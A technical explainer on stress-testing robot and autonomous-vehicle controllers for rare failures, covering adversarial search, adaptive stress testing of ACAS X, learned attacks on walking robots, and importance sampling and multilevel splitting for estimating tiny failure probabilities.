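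Random noise is still a reasonable model of some sensor errors. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) draws noise from a sphere of radius 0.05 around each observation and measures how much the driving controller's action changes. For the paper's own controller, the measured change never exceeded 0.15. This test helps judge whether ordinary noise will make the ride uncomfortable, but it doesn't limit how much noise in the worst direction could change the action.

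### Coincidences and timing

The weighted sum assumes that many small contributions can substitute for one another, but some failures require several things to happen in the same rollout. Suppose the robot falls only if a foot lands on a wet patch, a strong push comes from the left, one knee motor is weak, the battery is low, the orientation estimate is off by two degrees, and the user commands a sharp turn.

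Suppose a robot falls only when six conditions coincide, and each occurs independently in 10% of rollouts. All six then coincide in $0.1^6$ of rollouts, or one in a million. In 100,000 random rollouts, a tester would see each condition about 10,000 times and each pair about 1,000 times, but would have only a 10% chance of seeing the fall.

Treating steps as independent is a strong assumption. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) points out that neglecting even a small correlation between steps can make a real failure impossible to discover.

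The earlier example of 15 strong leftward pushes in a row shows how much more likely a streak becomes when strong pushes tend to come in runs. If one push in ten is still strong enough, but another strong push follows each one 80% of the time, the chance of a streak from any given starting step rises from $10^{-15}$ to $0.1 \times 0.8^{14}$, or about 1 in 230.

Timing can also hide a failure. Zhang and colleagues describe a rollout in which their attacker left the humanoid alone while it walked on flat ground, then made it fall by perturbing it for only a few steps as it was about to climb stairs. If the vulnerable moment lasts 5 of the 500 steps, a single disturbance at a random step has a 1% chance of hitting it. If the disturbance must also come from a particular 36-degree range of directions, the chance is 0.1%. Noise at every step would always cover the vulnerable moment, but 12 torques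 over 5 steps form a 60-dimensional vector that must still point in a harmful direction.

A grid is as hopeless here as it was for the pushes, and each extra step makes it worse. Even if each stray torque could take only two values, there would be 4,096 combinations at one step, about 17 million over two steps and 69 billion over three. This is the "curse of dimensionality", which Liu and Feng distinguish from their curse of rarity. If a tester knows only that a function of $d$ variables has a certain maximum rate of change, finding its minimum to within $\epsilon$ on a grid takes on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^d$ evaluations.

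### Failures that give no warning

A test that records only whether the robot fell discards most of the information in each rollout. In the stray-torque example, 1,000 rollouts would almost certainly produce 1,000 successes, and the record would look the same if failure were ten standard deviations away instead of five. A tester who also recorded the margin would see that it was usually between 12 and 18 centimetres but dropped to about 5 in the worst rollout, which would be a good reason to look further.

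The margin helps only if it shrinks gradually as a failure gets closer. When a foot swings over the edge of a step, it may clear the edge by a millimetre and land normally, or catch it and trip the robot. The body's height can be almost the same in both rollouts until contact. The six-condition failure has the same problem if any five of the conditions leave the walk unchanged. A tester might see many rollouts that meet five conditions and still have a comfortable margin.

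The failure may also depend on a hidden state, something that affects the robot but that the test neither varies nor records. For example, a motor might overheat after 20 minutes of continuous walking. If every rollout starts with a cool motor and ends after ten seconds, no number of rollouts will find this failure. The tester would have to run longer rollouts or start some with a hot motor.

### What the closed loop does to a disturbance

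In a closed loop, the effect of a disturbance can shrink or grow with every step. If the controller removes 5% of a deviation per step, only 0.6% of it remains after 100 steps. If the deviation grows by 5% per step, it is 131 times as large after 100 steps. Engineers measure this with the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical rollouts move apart. A negative exponent means they converge.

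Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated this exponent for simulated tasks under controllers trained with three algorithms. With two of them, SAC and TD3, the exponents were negative on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, so the effect of a small disturbance died away. On the walking and running tasks, all three algorithms produced positive exponents. In one case, changing a walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to a clearly different rollout after about 50 steps. The robots had exponents of zero without a controller, so the controllers caused the instability.

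Two rollouts can diverge without either robot falling, since both may keep walking out of step with each other. But Young and Pugeault also found that certain tiny changes to a walker's starting state could sharply reduce its total reward, even though the controller performed well on average. In such cases, a successful rollout is poor evidence about others that start almost identically. The weighted sum also stops being valid after a very small disturbance, and a tester can't assume that the margin will change smoothly on the way to a failure.

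A controller that damps disturbances makes the tester's job easier. If the effect of a stray torque shrinks by 5% per step, the 45 steps before the robot's lowest point carry 99% of the squared weight in $g$. Only $45 \times 12 = 540$ of the 6,000 torques then matter much. This number is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which disturbances noticeably change the outcome. In those 540 dimensions, ordinary noise has a length of about 23, compared with 5 for the likeliest failure, so the gap is much smaller than in the full 6,000 dimensions.

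*Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) sets out control theory's two standard measures for this comparison in linear systems. The $\mathcal{H}_2$ norm is the typical size of the output when the disturbance is random noise. The $\mathcal{H}_\infty$ norm is the largest possible ratio of output size to disturbance size.

If a single deviation $z$ shrinks by 5% per step and each step adds a new disturbance $w$, then $z_{t+1} = 0.95\, z_t + w_t$. Independent random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 give $z$ a typical size of $1/\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 3.2$. A constant disturbance of 1, the worst case for disturbances of that size, pushes $z$ to $1/(1 - 0.95) = 20$. The worst-case deviation is therefore about six times the typical random one, whether the task lasts 500 steps or 5,000.

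Without damping, the gap between the effects of worst-case and random disturbances would keep growing. After 500 steps, a constant disturbance of 1 would move $z$ by 500, while random disturbances would move it by about $\sqrt{500} \approx 22$. After 5,000 steps, the figures would be 5,000 and 71. Long tasks therefore widen the gap most when the controller doesn't correct the effects of disturbances.

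A tester can also reduce the dimension, for instance by holding each stray torque constant for the whole rollout. This leaves 12 numbers, and a random disturbance is then only $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ times weaker than the worst constant one. However, this restriction excludes failures that need the torques to change direction with each stride. Lipkis and Agogino raise a similar objection to steering a search by hand toward expected failures, since the search may never find the ones the tester didn't think of.

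### Longer tasks also give more chances to fail

Some failures don't need a long sequence of events. Suppose that at every step, whatever happened before, the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of falling. Over a rollout of 500 steps, the failure probability is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{500} \approx 0.0005,$$

or 1 in 2,000. At 50 steps per second, the robot has a 16% chance of falling in an hour of walking and a 76% chance in an eight-hour shift. A failure that looks negligible at any one step becomes easy to find if the tester simply lets the robot walk for long enough. One eight-hour rollout is also about as informative as 2,880 ten-second ones, since both contain the same number of steps.

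When a failure requires a particular sequence, the length of that sequence affects the chance of failure far more than the length of the task does. If pushes are independent, extending the task from 500 steps to 1,000 roughly doubles the chance of a fall, because a streak of 15 strong pushes has about twice as many places to begin. If the robot needed 16 strong pushes to fall instead of 15, the chance would be about ten times smaller.

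## Can a search be steered toward failures?

In the stray-torque example, a tester needs about 3.5 million random rollouts to see one fall, because random torques almost never line up with the harmful direction $g$. A tester who records the margin can find that direction. One rollout without stray torques gives a baseline. In each of the next 6,000 rollouts, the tester sets a single torque to 1 newton-metre and measures how much the margin changes, typically by about 0.4 millimetres. These changes give the weights in $g$. In a final rollout, the tester applies torques in proportion to the weights, with a total length just over 5, and the robot falls. The procedure takes 6,002 rollouts, almost 600 times fewer than random testing.

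The weighted sum would hold less exactly for a real walking controller, and one pass would rarely be enough. Practical falsification methods also learn from earlier rollouts, but they differ in what they require from the simulator and which failures they tend to find.

### Following the margin downhill

Robustness-guided falsification searches for the disturbance sequence with the lowest margin. The tool S-TaLiRo does this with general-purpose optimisers such as simulated annealing (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018, *Adaptive Stress Testing*). Simulated annealing starts from a random disturbance sequence, changes it slightly and runs the simulator again. If the margin fell, the search continues from the new sequence. If it rose, the search usually returns to the previous sequence but sometimes keeps the new one, more often early on than later. The search ends when the margin reaches zero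 or the budget runs out.

The method needs only the margin of each finished rollout from the simulator, but that margin must be graded. If the simulator reports only whether the robot fell, all successful rollouts look the same and the search is no better guided than random testing. The same happens when near misses don't change the margin, such as when a foot clears a step by a millimetre.

A search guided by a graded margin can still get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the margin larger although a much lower margin exists elsewhere. Suppose the walking robot receives one constant sideways push. As a leftward push grows to 60 newtons, the margin shrinks from 15 centimetres to 4. Beyond 60 newtons, the robot takes a wide recovery step and the margin grows again. Rightward pushes have no visible effect up to 80 newtons, but at 90 the robot falls. A search that starts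 from zero and only accepts lower margins will stop at 60 newtons to the left without finding a failure. Restarting from many random points makes this less likely but requires more rollouts.

### Adaptive stress testing

The failure with the lowest margin may also be one that would never happen in practice. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid the crash, so we learn little from finding it. Their method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely failure instead.

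A learning program called the adversary controls the disturbances. At each step it picks a disturbance $x_t$, and the simulator moves the robot and controller forward by one step. The adversary repeats this until the rollout ends, receives a reward, and uses the reward to choose better disturbances in later rollouts. Its objective is

$$\max_{x_0, \dots, x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the rollout ending in failure,}$$

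where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the likelihood of the disturbance in the current state $s_t$. The product is the likelihood of the whole path if disturbances at different steps are independent given the state.

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so Lee and colleagues turned this product into a sum:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the rollout ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

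The constant $R_E$ is a bonus for causing a failure. The miss distance $d$, much like the margin, measures how close the rollout came to failing, so the adversary has something to improve before it finds a failure.

Ranking paths by the sum of their log-likelihoods gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms and a larger number has a larger logarithm. Suppose two failing paths have two steps each. The first has step likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.1, with a product of 0.01 and a log sum of −4.6. The second has step likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.001, with a product of 0.0005 and a log sum of −7.6. Both receive the same bonus, so the first path ranks higher under either measure.

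However, the bonus has to be large enough. In the stray-torque example, each torque has a Gaussian distribution, so the log-likelihood of a 500-step path is a constant minus half its squared length. The most likely failure has a length of 5 and scores 12.5 less than a path without any torques. If the tester measures the miss distance in metres and sets $R_E$ to zero, the undisturbed path loses only 0.15 for not failing, so the search would favour it over the failure.

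In many dimensions, the most likely failure can also look quite unlike the failures that occur in practice. In the example, the noise vector for the most likely failure has a length of 5, while ordinary noise has a length of about 77. A typical failing rollout has a component of about 5 along $g$ plus ordinary noise in all the other directions.

### Searching a simulator with hidden state

If the adversary can read the simulator's state, standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train it. Many simulators don't expose their state, so Lee and colleagues developed a version that controls only the simulator's random numbers. At each step, the adversary supplies a seed, a number that determines the output of the random number generator, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from $p$. The simulator returns the disturbance's likelihood, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance.

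A list of seeds is then enough to identify a state. To return to the state after step 20, the program resets the simulator and replays the first 20 seeds, without needing to read the state itself.

The search builds a tree in which each node is such a list. From any node, the program can try a new seed or go back to one it has already tried. It limits the number of seeds at a node with $N$ visits to about $k N^\alpha$. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a node with 100 visits has about 25 seeds. When the program does not add a new one, it chooses the seed with the highest value of

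$$Q + c \sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the average reward collected after choosing that seed, $n$ is the number of times the program has chosen it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours seeds it has rarely tried. When the program reaches a node it hasn't visited before, it finishes the rollout with random seeds and updates the averages along the path. It also stores the best complete path found so far.

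A tree search can help find failures like that of the walking robot that falls after 15 strong leftward pushes in a row. Suppose each strong push lowered the body a little, so the search could detect it immediately. One push in ten is strong, so the search would need about ten seeds to find one. It could then keep that push and continue from there, finding all 15 after about 150 tries. In practice, the miss distance is known only at the end of the rollout, and the random remainder of the rollout adds noise to it, so the search needs more tries.

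### Near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The Federal Aviation Administration supplied the system as a compiled program with hidden internal state. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, the same limits as in the earlier two-aircraft specification.

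The study ran one search on each of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. A statistical model built from radar recordings of American airspace supplied the starting positions and the pilots' ordinary manoeuvres. The adversary influenced those manoeuvres by choosing seeds. The simulated pilots obeyed ACAS X's vertical commands five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The sensors had no noise. Each search ran 2,000 iterations of up to 50 one-second steps, and 18 of the 100 searches found a near mid-air collision.

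In one of these collisions, the two aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot responded. The lower aircraft then began to climb toward the other, and the instruction was reversed too late. Most of the collisions had several causes, such as a badly timed crossing and a turn that brought the aircraft together sooner.

Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with ordinary random sampling, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. Matching computing time rather than the number of rollouts accounts for the extra work of maintaining the tree. The tree search found more collisions when given more time, while random sampling found none at any of the time limits.

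For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a collision was impossible or the search had missed one. The 18% depends on how long the search ran as well as on ACAS X, so it is not a failure probability. The rising curve in the timed comparison suggests that a longer search would have found more collisions.

Some of the failures were unlikely to happen in practice. In several, a pilot flew against the instruction during the response delay before obeying it. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated vertically toward another just before they passed. Lee and colleagues argue that such sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the earlier traffic alerts that warn real pilots. The search ranks failures by the simulator's probabilities, so an error in the pilot model can change which failure looks most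 likely.

Searches of 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 iterations each, found collisions in 25. In some of these collisions, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and followed the same climb rate, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The search was not set up to look for this design weakness, which the ACAS X developers already knew about and were working on.

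The same approach can compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, in parallel simulators and rewarded failures that occurred in only one. They searched 2,700 encounters, kept the ten best paths from each, and found 28 collisions that occurred under ACAS X but not TCAS, from 10 starting situations. The reverse search found 39 collisions that occurred only under TCAS, from 22 starting situations. A developer could use this method to look for new weaknesses after changing a controller, even if the new version is safer overall.

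### What a differentiable simulator adds

Measuring the 6,000 torque weights one at a time took 6,001 rollouts. A differentiable simulator can calculate them all from one. It records the rollout's operations, then works backward through them with the chain rule to get the gradient, which is how much a small change in each disturbance would change the margin. In the stray-torque example, the tester would then need only one more rollout to make the robot fall.

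The whole chain from disturbance to margin has to be differentiable, including the physics, the controller and the margin itself. If the controller uses a camera, the program that draws the images must be differentiable too. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, built such a chain for robots with cameras and provided a version that works without gradients.

They object to searches that simply follow the gradient toward the worst failure, because these usually return a single failure that may be only locally the worst. If developers then retrain the controller on a few similar failures, it may overfit to them and remain vulnerable to others. RADIUM instead draws a varied set of failures by sampling. For a disturbance $x$ that does not cause failure, it assigns a weight of

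$$p(x)\, e^{-\tau m(x)},$$

where the margin $m(x)$ is measured in units of the designer's cost function. At $\tau = 0$, the weight is just the ordinary likelihood of the disturbance. As $\tau$ rises toward 1, disturbances with small margins count for more. At $\tau = 1$, a margin of 2 receives about 20 times the weight of a margin of 5, if both disturbances are equally likely. Once a rollout fails, greater severity can raise its weight by at most a further factor of 2.7, so a few extreme failures don't crowd out milder ones.

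RADIUM keeps a population of disturbances and changes each one in small steps. Each step moves a disturbance along the gradient toward higher weight and adds random noise. The program then accepts or rejects the result by a rule that samples disturbances in proportion to their weights. The noise helps the disturbances leave local optima, and the gradual increase in $\tau$ lets them spread out before they concentrate on failures. After each round, the program adjusts the controller and searches again, because the disturbances that made the old controller fail may not make the new one fail.

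Dawson and colleagues report that their method found a more varied set of failures than optimisation-based falsification. The version that used gradients found solutions with up to 10 times lower cost than the gradient-free version and needed up to 50% fewer iterations. These are the best cases across their tasks, and each gradient also requires a backward pass through the simulator.

Long tasks with foot contacts are harder to search using gradients. If a deviation grows by 5% per step, a disturbance at the first step has an effect about 40 billion times as large after 500 steps. The gradient is then accurate only for extremely small changes, and following it further can move the search in an unhelpful direction. The opposite problem occurs when a foot narrowly misses an edge, because the gradient of the body's height doesn't reflect that a slightly different motion would make the foot catch.

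### Learning from weaker controllers

When failures are very rare, a search may have no useful margin to start from and no failures to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early DeepMind study, by using earlier versions of the same controller. A controller fails often during training, and its developers already have those rollouts. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network on them to predict the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.

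To test the finished controller, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran only the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the controller failed. Evaluating the predictor takes much less compute than a rollout. Its predicted probabilities don't need to be accurate either. A predictor that overestimates every probability by a factor of 1,000 picks the same starting conditions as an accurate one, because their order is unchanged.

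They tried this in two simulations. In one, a car drove on a track whose shape was set by the starting conditions, and any collision with a wall was a failure. In the other, a humanoid had to stay standing from different initial joint positions. The table gives the median and range of the number of rollouts needed to find a failure, over five controllers per task.

| Task | Random starting conditions | Starting conditions chosen by the predictor | Median saving |
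|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | 5 (3 to 11) | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 33 (19 to 56) | 3,100 times |

A humanoid controller trained for 300,000 rollouts failed once in 110,000. Random testing would need about 330,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the controller's training took. A simpler alternative to the predictor was to rerun the starting conditions that had caused falls in training, beginning with the latest. This took a median of about 10,000 rollouts. The predictor needed fewer, so its advantage didn't come only from repeating past failures.

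The method works only if the finished controller's failures are related to those of its earlier versions, as Uesato and colleagues note. For example, a controller might learn late in training to run instead of walk, and running could cause failures that no earlier version had. Their search also chose only the starting conditions and left later disturbances to chance. They used the same predictor to estimate the failure probability, which requires correcting for having chosen difficult cases.

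### Learned attacks on walking robots

The walking-robot example follows the set-up used by Shi and colleagues, who trained an adversary to control the pushes on a simulated ANYmal. They first ran four standard push tests on the robot: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum-strength pushes in random directions at the same interval, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary, with the same limit on force, made the robot fall every time.

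The comparison does not separate the effect of guidance from the effect of timing. The adversary could observe the robot and choose a new force every 0.02 seconds, whereas the standard tests changed the force at most once every two seconds. Some of the adversary's success may therefore come from force sequences that the standard tests could not produce.

Human testers did little better than the standard tests. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make the robot fall by using joysticks to push it and alter its commands. Three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary limited to five changes per second and without access to the joint measurements took 1.38 seconds.

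Whether the search worked depended on the adversary's reward. An adversary given the negative of the controller's reward, the obvious choice, never made the robot fall. The controller's reward was zero after a fall but could be negative while the robot walked badly, so the adversary got more reward by keeping the robot upright and making it walk badly. A tester who relied on this search might have concluded that the robot could not fall.

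Shi and colleagues instead penalised the adversary for every step that the robot remained standing. They added smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and overloading the motors. Training converged after 240 iterations with all of these terms, 650 without the terms for tilt and shaking, and 720 without the motor term. Like a graded margin, the extra rewards measured the adversary's progress long before the first fall.

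Without further limits, the adversary tended to switch the disturbance back and forth between its extremes. Real errors in a robot's orientation estimate vary more smoothly, so Shi and colleagues added a penalty that made the adversary's output smoother. They also limited how fast each disturbance could change. The resulting attacks were more realistic, but the penalty does not measure how likely they are.

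They then attacked a much stronger controller, which had walked in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground environments. The adversary could change the commanded velocity, add up to 3 degrees of error to the estimated orientation and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to the feet. Within these limits, no single kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but any two together did, so testing each kind separately would have missed the failure.

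Each training run usually settled on one attack, however many weaknesses the controller had. Changing the reward produced other attacks, including one in which the body struck a front leg and one that overloaded a knee motor. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues retrained a controller against leftward pushes, but it was still vulnerable to rightward pushes from a new adversary. Repeated attacks and repairs can find and fix several weaknesses, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they are not guaranteed to find them all.

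### Testing robot arms

More recently, *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) applied guided testing to a scripted pick-and-place controller on a simulated Franka arm. It varied eight properties of the task, including friction, the object's mass and size, and the number of obstacles. These values stayed fixed within each rollout, so the search covered test conditions, not sequences of disturbances.

Kim first spread 10,000 rollouts evenly over the possible conditions, and the arm succeeded in 33.3% of them. For each continuous property, the program then found the ranges in which between 30% and 70% of rollouts had succeeded. It ran another 10,000 rollouts where these ranges overlapped, and 63.9% succeeded. The second stage therefore found 3,615 failures, fewer than the first stage's 6,668. It was meant to map the boundary between success and failure, which is sensible when failures are common, but the results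 are little evidence of how well the method would find a one-in-a-million failure.

The extra data slightly improved a statistical model that predicted failures. The model's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, rose from 0.754 to 0.780. Kim attributes the improvement to sampling near the boundary. But the second model also had twice as much data, so a fair test would compare it with a model built from 20,000 evenly spread rollouts.

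Kim also derived a formula for the friction $\mu^*$ at which an object of mass $m$ kilograms has a 50% chance of success:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}.$$

For a 0.1-kilogram object, the formula gives 0.43, as Kim reports. For a 1-kilogram object, it gives 0.82, but Kim reports 0.62, so anyone who wants to use the formula as an operating limit should first check it against the raw results.

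*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches a video world model instead of a physics simulator. A video world model is a neural network that generates video of what a robot's cameras might see after a given sequence of actions. The model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into video. For the same actions, different noise can produce different outcomes, such as coffee beans that spill or stay in the bag. The noise therefore acts as the disturbance. It consists of 57,600 numbers in the robot-arm experiments and 921,600 in the driving experiments.

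The search needs a margin even when an event is hard to define in a formula. Seo and colleagues gave the video to a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about images, and asked whether the event had occurred. They used the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" as the margin. This margin is graded and differentiable, so the program can use an approximate gradient to adjust the noise.

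Without penalties, such a search can move to noise unlike any used to train the world model, and the video then stops making sense. Seo and colleagues penalise noise whose length differs from the usual value, which is 240 for an array of 57,600 numbers, and noise that contains correlations or repeating patterns. These penalties also address the problem that the most likely failure in many dimensions may look unlike ordinary noise, because the search has to find a failure that still resembles it.

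The evaluation used 100 recorded failures from six robot-arm tasks. For each one, the method received only the first images and the robot's actions. Steering raised the share of failures that appeared in the generated videos from 54% to 94%. This test could not measure false alarms because all 100 cases were real failures, so a separate experiment measured them with a simple simulated car. The full method rarely predicted failures that the car's true dynamics ruled out, but it predicted many such failures without the penalties on unusual noise.

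Seo and colleagues also used the search to weight training data for $\pi_{0.5}$, a general-purpose robot controller. Successful demonstrations can contain risky actions that happened to work, and the search helped to identify them. The researchers fine-tuned the controller on 40 successful demonstrations per task, but reduced a demonstration's weight to a tenth if the steered video showed the same actions failing. The controller's success rate rose from 39% to 71%, measured over 20 rollouts per task.

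The method takes several minutes to generate each video. Someone has to describe the failure in words beforehand, so the search can miss failures that nobody thought of. The search may also raise the vision-language model's score without meaningfully changing what happens in the video.

### When the simulator is wrong

Any search for low margins will also exploit errors in the simulator. If the simulated floor lets a foot sink through it at one angle, an adversary may quickly find that angle and make the robot fall in a way that is impossible on a real floor. Random testing would rarely encounter the same error.

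Shi and colleagues checked for this by running an attack on a real ANYmal. They used only false orientation readings and altered commands, because they could not reproduce the simulated forces accurately. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality, and they stopped the real test before the robot hit the ground. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed upright in both. This agreement between simulation and reality at both error sizes is good evidence that the failure comes from the controller. After they retrained the controller, new attacks with errors of up to 5 degrees failed both in simulation and on the real robot, although this does not prove that no successful attack exists.

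A controller's results can also differ greatly between two simulators. Kim fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, a robot controller from NVIDIA that takes camera images and written instructions. It succeeded in 97.65% of rollouts on a benchmark in the simulator MuJoCo but in none of 68 scenarios in another simulator, Isaac Sim. The objects, scenes and camera positions also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the simulator alone. A scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios, so the tasks were possible. But it presumably didn't depend on the camera images, so its success doesn't rule out a problem with the images GR00T received.

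A search can also miss failures because the simulator cannot produce them. Seo and colleagues steered two versions of a driving world model toward collisions. The version trained on collision videos generated them, but the original did not, so a tester who used only the original would have found no crashes, however long the search ran.

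## Can a tiny failure probability be estimated without brute force?

A guided search deliberately makes failures more common, so the share of its rollouts that fail no longer estimates the failure probability. For example, if an adversary makes a walking robot fall every time, the tester still learns very little about how often ordinary pushes would make it fall. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure, with a smaller weight the more the search increased that failure's probability.

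### Weighting each failure

Instead of drawing rollouts from $p$, the tester draws them from another distribution $q$, chosen to produce more failures. Let $x$ stand for everything random in a rollout, including the starting state. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the integral for the failure probability gives

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int_F p(x)\, dx = \int_F \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, q(x)\, dx = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q} \left[ \mathbb{1}\{ m(x) \le 0 \}\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \right].$$

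The last expression is an average over rollouts drawn from $q$, in which a success counts as zero and a failure counts as $p(x)/q(x)$. A failure that is 1,000 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$ counts as 1/1,000. The estimate is correct on average for any $q$ that can produce every failure $p$ can, but its accuracy depends heavily on the choice of $q$.

The ideal $q$ is $p$ restricted to the failure region and rescaled, which equals $p(x)/P_{\text{fail}}$ inside $F$ and zero outside it. Every rollout drawn from it fails and has a weight of exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, so one rollout gives the answer with no error. But computing that weight requires already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$, so practical methods approximate this distribution without requiring that value.

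Even a rough approximation can save a great deal. In the stray-torque example, failure comes down to a single Gaussian number exceeding 5, which has a probability of $2.87 \times 10^{-7}$. Plain random testing needs about 349 million draws to estimate this with a relative error of 10%. If the tester draws from a Gaussian centred at 5 instead, half of the draws fail, and each failure has a weight of

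$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-5)^2/2}} = e^{12.5 - 5x}.$$

A draw of exactly 5 counts as 3.7 in a million, and a draw of 6 counts as 2.5 in 100 million. The average squared weight, with successes counted as zero, is

$$e^{25} \left( 1 - \Phi(10) \right) \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-13} \approx 6.7\, P_{\text{fail}}^2.$$

The relative variance of one draw is 6.7 − 1 = 5.7, and dividing this by the number of draws gives the squared relative error. About 570 draws are therefore enough for a 10% error, roughly 600,000 times fewer than plain testing requires.

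The same 570 rollouts would be enough for all 6,000 torques if the tester added 5 times the harmful direction $g$ to the ordinary noise. The weight then depends only on $g \cdot x$, however many torques there are. Measuring $g$ first took 6,001 rollouts, so the whole estimate takes fewer than 7,000. But if the direction is wrong and the shift also has a component of length 3 at right angles to $g$, the average squared weight grows by a factor of $e^9$, or about 8,100, and the tester needs 5.4 million rollouts.

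### What a long task does to the weights

When the disturbances at different steps are independent, the weight of a rollout is a product with one factor per step:

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}.$$

Suppose $q$ shifts Gaussian noise by half a standard deviation at every step, but only a few steps affect whether the robot falls. Each irrelevant step leaves the average weight unchanged but multiplies the average squared weight by $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.28. Ten such steps multiply it by about 12, fifty by about 270,000 and 500 by about $10^{54}$. The number of rollouts needed grows almost in proportion to the average squared weight, even though shifting the noise at these steps doesn't make a fall more likely.

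The irrelevant factors also make the weights very unequal. Across fifty irrelevant steps, the product of these factors has a mean of 1 but a median of only 0.002. Most rollouts therefore contribute almost nothing to the average, which depends on a few with very large weights. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy. If a modest sample contains none of these high-weight rollouts, as may happen, the estimate is too low.

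### Learning where to sample

The cross-entropy method finds $q$ in rounds. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as Gaussians with an adjustable mean, and starts with $q = p$. In each round, the program draws rollouts from the current $q$ and keeps a fixed share with the lowest margins. It then fits a new $q$ to them, weighting each one by $p/q$ to correct for sampling from $q$ instead of $p$. Once enough rollouts fail, it fits $q$ to the failures alone. The fit minimises cross-entropy, a measure of distance between $q$ and the ideal distribution, which gives the method its name.

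In the one-dimensional example, keeping the highest 10% of the draws moves the mean of $q$ from 0 to about 1.75 in the first round, then to 3.32, 4.80 and 5.19. Four rounds of 1,000 draws would get close to these values, although the first round would almost certainly contain no failures.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the method to a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California, where five other vehicles surrounded the car under test. They trained a neural network on recorded traffic to imitate human drivers. The disturbance consisted of close to 500 numbers: the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 weights of that network. A rollout counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. Under the learned distribution, the other vehicles boxed the car in, and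 those behind it drove 20% faster.

It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous rollouts as plain sampling. This improvement is small compared with the one in the one-dimensional example, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues kept $q$ close to $p$ to keep the weights numerically stable and the other drivers believable.

The saving also leaves out the rollouts needed to learn $q$. For a controller that used a laser scanner, the program ran 100 rounds of 5,000 rollouts to learn $q$ and another 100,000 rollouts to estimate the probability of the rarest event. The estimate was $19.8 \times 10^{-6}$, with a standard error of $8.9 \times 10^{-6}$. Plain sampling with all 600,000 rollouts would have had a standard error of about $4.6 \times 10^{-6}$, judging by the $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ that O'Kelly and colleagues measured with 1.3 million. For a second controller, which used camera images, they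 learned $q$ with only 20,000 rollouts, and the method remained more precise than plain sampling even with those rollouts counted.

### Multiplying likelier steps

Multilevel splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. If the margin drops below a first level in 10% of rollouts, below a second level in 10% of those, and so on, then six levels give

$$0.1^6 = 10^{-6}.$$

The program runs a batch of rollouts and sets the first level at the margin that only the lowest tenth reach. It discards the others and refills the batch with copies of that tenth. It then slightly changes the disturbances in each copy. It rejects any change that raises the margin above the level, and uses a rule that preserves relative likelihoods under $p$ to decide whether to keep the others. It sets the next level from the new batch in the same way. The last level is the failure threshold, so the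 sixth batch provides examples of failures as well as an estimate of their probability.

With $N$ independent rollouts per batch, each level adds $9/N$ to the squared relative error, so six levels add $54/N$. Reducing the relative error to 10% therefore takes 5,400 rollouts per batch, or 32,400 in all, compared with 100 million for plain testing. In practice, the copies begin as duplicates, and the program has to change each one several times before it differs enough from the others. At ten changes per copy, the total rises to about 275,000 rollouts.

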